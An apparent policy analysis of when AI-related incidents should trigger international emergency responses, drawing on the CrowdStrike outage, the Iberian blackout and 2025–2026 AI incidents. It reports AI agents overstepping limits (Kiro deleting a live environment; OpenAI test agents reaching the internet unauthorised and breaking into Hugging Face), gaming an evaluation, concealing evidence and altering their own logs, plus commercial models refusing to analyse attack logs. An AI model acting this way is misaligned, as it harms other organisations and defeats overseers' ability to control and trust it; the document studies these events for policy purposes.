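CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for intruders from the moment a computer starts. At 04:09 UTC on a Friday, the company released a routine update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand.

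Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a running alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. But many of those machines were used for important work. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted hospitals, banks and stock exchanges, as Sweeney, Haworth and El-Bawab reported in *CrowdStrike says widespread disruptions were not the result of security incident* (2024).

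Suspicion of an attack did not last long. On Friday afternoon in Australia, the country's national cyber security coordinator, Michelle McGuinness, said she had no information suggesting a cyber incident. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, denied that it was an attack while it was still morning in Europe. In its first alert, a little over eleven hours after the update, CISA relayed CrowdStrike's finding that the update was to blame. CrowdStrike had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, since a break-in at a security company would look worse than a bug. But outsiders could check part of its account using the records that computers keep when they crash, and Microsoft published its own analysis of such records eight days later.

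CrowdStrike published the full explanation on 6 August, when about 99% of its Windows installations had been back online for a week. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update could check 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Tests and earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up. The update of 19 July did check it, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

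Someone could reasonably have asked on the first day whether AI was involved, because CrowdStrike's product includes AI models that look for threats. CrowdStrike explained in its preliminary review, nearly five days after the outage began, that the faulty file was separate from those models. Under a loose reading of Truby's definition, AI might have remained a plausible cause until then, although one telephone call to CrowdStrike would probably have ruled it out.

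If the suspicion had led only to calls and warnings, it would have changed little. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update before most American officials were awake, and CISA went on to hold online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, according to CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). Containment would have done harm, because governments that told companies to switch off AI-based security software as a precaution would have exposed working computers on a day when criminals were already sending phishing emails about the outage.

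### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Voltages on Spain's grid had been unstable all morning. At 12:03 the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, saw an unusual oscillation and followed its normal procedure. This calmed the oscillation but also raised the voltage.

The collapse took about half a minute, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. Power plants in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and about 20 seconds later the grid lost much larger amounts of power elsewhere in Spain. The main lines to France and Morocco cut out at 12:33:21, and nine seconds later the system had collapsed.

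All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout for more than 20 years. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers stuck on trains. Engineers had fully restored Portugal's transmission network by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, first addressed the country at six in the evening. He said he had no conclusive information about the cause, ruled nothing out and asked people not to speculate, according to his office's account of the speech (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez*, 2025). By then, although the cause was still unknown, the National Security Council had met, France and Morocco were sending power, and three regions had asked the national government to take over their emergency response.

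Investigators took seven weeks to rule out an attack as the cause of the Spanish blackout, partly because Red Eléctrica could report only on its own systems. On 29 April it announced that it had found no intrusion in its control systems, but it called this finding preliminary, as Clark and Weise reported in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (2025). Sánchez wanted an independent answer, so two Spanish cybersecurity bodies also examined the records of private electricity companies, according to La Moncloa. José Luis Calama, a National Court judge, opened a separate inquiry because cyberterrorism was a possible cause, according to Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025).

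The government presented its findings on 17 June. More than 75 people in six teams had found no evidence of a cyberattack on the operator, the regional control centres or the power plants, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025). The search was still useful because they found security weaknesses that someone could exploit in future.

A European panel of 49 experts published the final explanation on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required. When the voltage rose too far, plants disconnected to protect themselves. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants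 disconnected. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, and none of the main ones is an AI system.

If a rule on suspected AI involvement had been in force that afternoon, an official could have called AI a plausible cause, because power companies use a lot of automated forecasting and control. It might have taken until June to show otherwise. Extra calls to neighbouring countries would have changed nothing, because Red Eléctrica was already coordinating with its European counterparts (Red Eléctrica, 2025). An early order to save records might have helped, whether or not it mentioned AI, because the Spanish investigators had to work with contradictory or incomplete data and never received some information.

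Switching critical infrastructure to manual control, which is on Truby's list of containment measures, could have made things worse. Spanish operators already had to switch on by hand some of the equipment that lowers voltage. They had connected only about 58% of its capacity when the voltage shot up, and there was no time to connect the rest.

### Amazon's coding tool and the December 2025 interruption

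Investigators eventually explained both of those outages. In a much smaller case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, most of the facts came out within about two months, but people still disagreed about whether AI was the cause.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. Its sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

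Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, caused the interruption, not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence because the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand.

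The two accounts overlap. Amazon does not deny that engineers used Kiro or that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts differ mainly over the cause. If both are right, the interruption required both overly broad permissions and an agent that deleted a working system. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person would not necessarily have done it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense on either account.

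The accounts conflict more directly on how long the interruption lasted, which Amazon called brief without giving a figure. They also disagree about a second incident. Amazon said the claim of another AI-related event at AWS was entirely false, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Outages on Amazon's shopping site led to a similar argument in March 2026. An internal document named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them, according to Fortune (2026), which cites CNBC. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI. The OECD's definition includes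 harm that AI use indirectly leads to, so by Amazon's own account the incident might qualify if the outage did enough damage.

If the definition required that AI caused the outage, whether the December interruption met that requirement would depend on whose account responders believed. A rule that counted suspected involvement would avoid that dispute, because nobody seriously disputes that Kiro was involved. The interruption would not have qualified under either rule, because the failure of one cost-tracking service is far from an international emergency.

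The same dispute would matter much more in the payments case. The company could truthfully say it had given its agent too many permissions and report the whole outage as user error. Companies in other countries might then have no reason to check what their own agents could do.

### The case for ignoring the cause

Governments would have to inform each other, help hospitals and food shops keep going, and tell the public what was happening, whether hackers, a bad update or an AI agent had stopped the payments. A cause-neutral trigger would let them start as soon as the effects were large enough, and the company couldn't delay them by arguing about what went wrong. No one would have to blame a foreign company's AI model first. After its blackout, Spain restored power seven weeks before it could rule out an attack.

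The argument is stronger for governments than for engineers, whose first step can fail if it was designed for a different cause. As the Iberian grid failed, automatic defences cut off some customers, a standard remedy when a grid has too little power. But the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers couldn't stop the collapse.

### Triggers in European and UN rules

European law already has something close to a cause-neutral trigger. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 23 requires them to send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must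 send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report covering the likely root cause within a month of that notification.

Where applicable, the early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether the incident could affect other countries. The organisation must send the warning within a day, whether or not it suspects such an act. A question about suspected AI involvement could easily be added alongside the one about malice, as long as "don't know" was an acceptable answer.

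NIS2 may not cover a pure voltage problem, because an incident under the directive has to compromise data, or services provided or accessed through computer systems. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but neither Spain nor Portugal had done so when the blackout struck.

Financial firms follow DORA's reporting rules instead. The detailed rules include a two-hour downtime threshold for services that support critical functions, as well as thresholds for clients, countries, duration and cost. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of the thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss is enough without a second threshold, so classification under DORA depends partly on the cause. Firms must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as one, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of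 it.

If DORA covered the payments company, the number of clients and countries affected would be enough to classify the failure as major by eleven on Friday. Supervisors would then have a report by three that afternoon, far sooner than under most of the AI laws, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent was to blame. With much higher thresholds, the same method could work for an international emergency. It resembles WHO's test, which requires a yes to two of four questions, but it would be harder to manipulate because people can count most of the effects.

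The UN has considered a trigger that does not depend on the cause, on a much larger scale. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform, a temporary arrangement to bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts during a global crisis. It would start automatically once a crisis was large enough, whatever its type.

The UN Secretary-General's 2023 policy brief on an emergency platform defined complex global shocks as events that severely harm a significant share of the world's population and affect several sectors. Its examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The proposal no longer included an automatic trigger, and the Secretary-General would decide when to convene a platform, in consultation with governments and others. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked him to consider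 ways of strengthening the UN's response to such shocks within existing authorities.

The Iberian blackout would have fallen far short of that standard, because nearly all the damage was in two countries. The CrowdStrike outage affected far more of the world, but it probably wouldn't have qualified either, because most services recovered within days. Even in a much worse event, a platform that begins with consultations would be more useful after the first week than in the first hours.

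### First steps that apply only to AI

A trigger that applied whatever the cause of an outage would get officials talking by telephone, but unless they suspected AI, they would not know to call the developer of the model behind the payments agent. The payments company can see only what its own agent did, but the developer may be able to search its logs for other customers whose agents behaved the same way that morning, and warn them.

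The developer may also hold evidence that the payments company lacks, such as a record of the requests the model received. Asking the developer to keep that record takes little effort, but it has to be done before any scheduled deletion.

Suspending a model is a much bigger step. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, also lists less drastic options, including restricting access to a model, changing its settings or rolling back a service that uses it. They want governments to agree beforehand on who can authorise each step and to understand how it would affect essential services that rely on the model. Chatham House says developers should build the necessary controls into their systems in advance. It distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip when a system produces certain dangerous outputs, from kill switches, which pause or shut down the system.

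The CrowdStrike and Iberian cases can't show how well these steps would work, because no AI developer had anything to search for or suspend. Amazon's case isn't much of a test either, because Amazon owned both the service and the agent. In the payments failure, the agent, the model and the data centre might belong to different companies in different countries.

Governments could start the response based on the outage's effects alone, without evidence that AI was involved. In the first call, they could ask whether an AI system had access to whatever failed. If the answer was yes, or nobody knew, they could ask the companies to save their records and any known developer to search its logs. Suspending a model would need better evidence, because doing so could cause another outage.

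This arrangement would still miss dangerous events that have no visible effects. Grundy and Sadler point out that Australia's plans define a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might affect none of these. DORA's thresholds would not help either, because no customer would have lost a service. Governments would hear about such an event in time only if their rules had a separate trigger that specifically covered it and applied before any harm occurred.

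## How long it took to learn that AI was involved in recent incidents

Hardly anyone outside the companies concerned noticed the main AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 while they were happening. The incidents caused no power cuts or flight cancellations. AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, in some cases while spies were using the AI and in others during a developer's own tests. An emergency trigger based on visible effects would have missed these incidents.

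The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. Nobody had told the agents to do it. Hugging Face worked out within days that the intruder was an AI agent, but OpenAI didn't realise that the agents were its own until 20 July, nine days after they got into Hugging Face's main systems.

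### When each party found out

| Incident | Began | First noticed | AI suspected | AI's role confirmed | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Anthropic's Claude | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic; by the victims, unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | During the same ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 July 2026; main attack 11–13 July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | By 16 July | AI by 16 July; OpenAI's models on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
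| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 10 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July 2026 |

The espionage dates come from a November 2025 report by Anthropic, which blamed a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google also disclosed a breach in 2026.

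The Australian government had the longest known wait. It heard about the access to the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 12 weeks after it happened. Somebody else had known about the access for at least ten days by then. Better detection could have shortened the wait before August, but the rest was a delay in passing on the news.

Anthropic noticed the spies first because they were using its commercial service, which it monitors for abuse. OpenAI was running its agents in an internal test, without the safeguards it applies to its products. The victim noticed that incident first, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's computers.

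### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

By the time Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July, it had already concluded that AI was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It adds that the software around the model looked like a tool for security research, and that the company didn't know which model the agents had used.

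Hugging Face suggested that the attacker might have been using a commercial model after disabling its safeguards, or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both suggestions were wrong, because the model's developer had reduced the safeguards itself for a test. Hugging Face also assumed that someone had wanted to break in. That was reasonable, but it shows how a list of plausible causes can leave out the real one. The payments engineers could make the same mistake with their three possible causes.

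Within a few days of noticing the intrusion, Hugging Face had established what had failed and that an AI system had taken part. It had also fixed the weakness, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It could do all this without knowing whose model was involved.

Hugging Face could be so sure that AI was involved partly because it had recovered some of the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which says the logs came from a machine that the agents had used as a base, hosted by another cloud provider. Hugging Face recovered them while it was stopping the intrusion and combined them with its own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The disclosure of 16 July already mentions a log of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face probably had the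 recovered logs by then.

Most victims can't count on recovering logs as Hugging Face did, and a server's record of commands doesn't show whether a person or a model chose them. Thousands of actions in a weekend suggest automation, but ordinary attack software can also work quickly. Without the recovered logs, Hugging Face might only have been able to say that it suspected AI.

The company first gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused to examine them because the material looked like an attack. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it says such work usually takes. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described this problem on 20 July, before the public knew that OpenAI was involved. Governments could easily fix this problem before an emergency by arranging for investigators to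 have access to a model that will examine such logs.

Detection may have been slower than necessary. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and one of the company's listed fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The company gave the date of detection only as "earlier this week", but the attack ended on Monday 13 July, so staff may not have seen the warning until they returned to work.

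### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the break-in. In late May one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July its security staff opened an incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Their repair inadvertently deleted the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the messages were.

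Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI would have had to recognise that agents exchanging notes were a danger to other companies when all the known damage was on its own network.

The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, while OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. The victim and the developer of the model were talking to each other, but neither knew that they were involved in the same incident.

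On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems. They traced it to a cybersecurity test and began stopping the test, but still saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they called Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

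OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. A legal deadline like California's, which starts at discovery, would have done little to speed up the disclosure, because most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered that it was involved.

If someone had asked all the large developers on 16 July to search their test systems for Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI might have found them three or four days earlier. Hugging Face would have gained little, because it had already removed the intruder. But OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters. An earlier search might have prevented that. A more dangerous group of agents could have used the delay to attack another company.

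The request could have gone to every developer in the same words, without accusing anyone, asking each to check for a short list of stolen credentials and server names and report back by the evening. This is probably the clearest practical lesson of the incident, because the two companies worked out whose agents were involved by comparing credentials, which required no special method for recognising AI.

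### Who could see the evidence

Investigators needed some evidence from each of three sources. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers, the machine that the agents had borrowed held a record of many of their actions, and OpenAI had the records that tied those actions to particular models.

A government would have struggled to get any of this information without the companies' help. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have appeared on a list of AI products on the market. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the test used a version with reduced safeguards and no customers who could have noticed something odd.

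Law enforcement agencies knew about the break-in by 16 July, but knowing this did not let them search the records of every AI developer. They would first have needed a reason to suspect OpenAI, and the best reason was in files that OpenAI had not yet examined.

Anthropic said that spies had used Claude in 2025 against about 30 organisations around the world, including government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. A targeted organisation could have found a stolen password without finding any sign of Claude, because the record of the spies' instructions was on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's account may well have been right, but outsiders mostly had no way to check it, and some security researchers complained that its report gave them no technical details for doing so.

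Sometimes neither the victim nor the developer supplies the main evidence. The wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a seven-week campaign in which one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets. The security company Gambit disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The page is anonymous, so it is weak evidence, but Hugging Face also got its best records from recovered materials. In both cases, the investigators were lucky that the intruder had left these materials behind.

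### Evidence that outsiders can't easily check

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a separate 91-page analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

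Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, much more than any outsider had been able to see before. OpenAI did not pay them, although it gave METR free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR said the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

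But OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives a slightly wider official scope, from 26 June, but says that almost everything it read was from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. So the investigators did not examine the missed warning in May or the decision to resume testing in July. They also did not check when OpenAI first suspected its own models, so the date of 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI's account.

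METR also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

METR had good access but still did not get a complete record. A small part of the activity was missing from its data. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the large volume of material, and it described those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the records it evaluated also contained small alterations made by the agents whose actions were recorded. Investigators therefore have to consider whether an AI agent could have changed the log of its own actions.

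The explanation of what the agents wanted also changed. On 16 July Hugging Face described a hostile attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to obtain the answers to a test. METR concluded in August that the agents had mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Knowing the motive helps responders guess what an intruder will do next. An intruder looking for test answers will probably ignore a hospital, but a criminal might not, and on the first weekend nobody at Hugging Face could have known which they were dealing with.

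Software that tries to recognise AI from its output is unlikely to close this gap soon. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how detection tools caught a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell in July because it carried an invisible watermark from an AI generator. When his office then released a real photograph, none of the tools could prove that it was genuine. Computer commands are even harder to check because they are short and usually carry no watermark, so investigators learn very little from finding no trace of AI in them.

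### Would any of these events have been an emergency?

None of the incidents in the table is known to have caused severe harm that a state could not handle. The espionage campaign crossed borders, and the theft of government secrets can do serious damage, but states routinely deal with espionage without declaring an international emergency. If a foreign company's agent entered the Medicare portal, that incident crossed a border too. Access alone is not severe harm, although a government would want to know within hours about an intruder in its health insurance system.

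The harm at Hugging Face was limited. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software. Both companies involved are American.

The risk looked worse for a few days. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face, a platform from which developers in many countries download AI models. If they had planted something harmful in a popular model, it could have spread to thousands of companies before anyone noticed. Hugging Face had to check its software before it could rule this out, and it announced on 16 July that the software was clean. Truby's definition covers events that *risk* severe cross-border harm, so under it there was a reasonable case for alerting other governments between the detection and the end of those checks.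 Governments could have done little beyond telling their own companies to delay downloads from Hugging Face. The case for an alert was much weaker by the time OpenAI confirmed its role on 20 July.

So the risk was greatest before anyone knew whose AI it was. A rule requiring proof of the model's identity would have delayed the alert until it was no longer useful. A rule requiring only proof that AI was involved would have allowed an earlier alert in this case, because Hugging Face established that quickly. But Hugging Face relied on logs that another victim might never have found.

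Schneier thought that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and he may be right. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had blamed a Chinese group for the espionage campaign, so an American official who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July might well have suspected China first. The official would have had four days to act on that suspicion before OpenAI found the credentials.

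### The UN panel and its critics

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. Common Dreams quotes the brief's finding that the agents had pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on an evaluation and concealing the evidence. The panel also found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at the same time.

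*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across national borders and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

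Other experts think the panel drew the wrong lesson. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a long-standing sceptic of such warnings, regards these incidents as engineering failures. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the company's liability.

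Much of OpenAI's account supports the critics, since its staff had seen the agents misbehave in May and its isolation of the tests failed more than once. The panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But weak isolation explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, and OpenAI found that related kinds of cheating had become more common during training. Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have been trying to get out.

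The break-in counts as AI involvement on either view, because the OECD's wording covers the development, use or malfunction of AI. An emergency definition therefore doesn't have to settle this argument, but the argument does affect who needs a warning. If the problem was OpenAI's poor isolation, the danger largely ended when OpenAI repaired it. If the cause was common training methods, other developers' agents might be doing the same thing, and those developers should have checked at once. Nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed break-ins during its own tests, which suggests that a warning to all developers was worth sending even if the faults were only in engineering.

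The idea of acting before harm occurs also came up at the UN on the day the brief appeared. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration saying that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres noted a call for an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A trigger based on what a model can do, before it causes harm, might have drawn attention to OpenAI's research model before July, if OpenAI had been required to report models it did not plan to release.

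### A registry of incidents

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee AI systems that are good at hacking. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the body would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and said voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

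A registry would help fill in the unknown cells in the table. If companies had to report when an event began, when they noticed it and when they told a government, researchers could see which delays were common and whether they were getting shorter. At present, the best-dated incident is the one that two companies chose to describe in detail, and it may not be typical.

Whether a registry could help during an incident depends on what companies would have to submit. Suppose Hugging Face had filed an entry on 16 July, and OpenAI had filed one on 19 July about the strange activity in its research systems. If the entries had been short public summaries, a reader might have seen an attack on one company and an internal fault at another. If they had included the stolen credentials and the outside storage account, in a form that only the registry's staff could search, a computer could have matched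 them within minutes. The confidential part of the registry would be more useful in an emergency than the public part. It would also need to accept entries from companies that didn't yet know whether they had a significant incident. OpenAI's staff might not have filed an entry on 5 July, even though they had found that an internal service was compromised, because all the damage they knew of was on OpenAI's own network.

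## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government has published rules for using it. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what such rules could require, because it obliged each side to warn the other about some unexplained events.

### From Woodside to Washington

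American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. Talks between their diplomats in Switzerland the next year went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The two countries did agree in late 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

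The idea came back in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides held a first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American officials announced plans for an "incident line" shortly before President Xi's state visit. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

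The two governments instead published a few sentences each, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and said the next exchange of views would take place by November. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" and places the exchange "in November".

"SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is probably harmless while both sides mean the same technology. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people,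 so a rule about "SI incidents" would need to define the term. Otherwise an official could argue that the rule didn't cover an ordinary payments agent.

### What November settled

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

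Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that they were expected to discuss the details of the channel that day. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, does not mention the incident channel.

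A separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place. The Shenzhen meeting might count as the exchange promised by November, but there is no public sign that it settled how the channel will work.

No published text defines a notifiable incident or specifies how sure a government must be that AI was involved before it uses the channel. The public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

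According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". If the final rules use that wording, a country will have to know that the models are its own before it can send a warning, which often takes time to establish. The United States could not have sent such a warning about the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

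VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who disagree about what the channel should carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger might be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on events that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face incident before anyone knew how bad the damage was, but it could also produce an alert every time an agent accessed the wrong database by mistake. Chan's approach would produce far fewer alerts, but only after harm had occurred.

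Both examples also assume that somebody knows an AI agent was responsible. The hospital's staff would know only that their computers had stopped.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side could read and translate a message before replying.

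The hotline's founding memorandum didn't say which events required a message. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in September 1971, specified some of them. Article 2 requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation. Article 3 requires the same when their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

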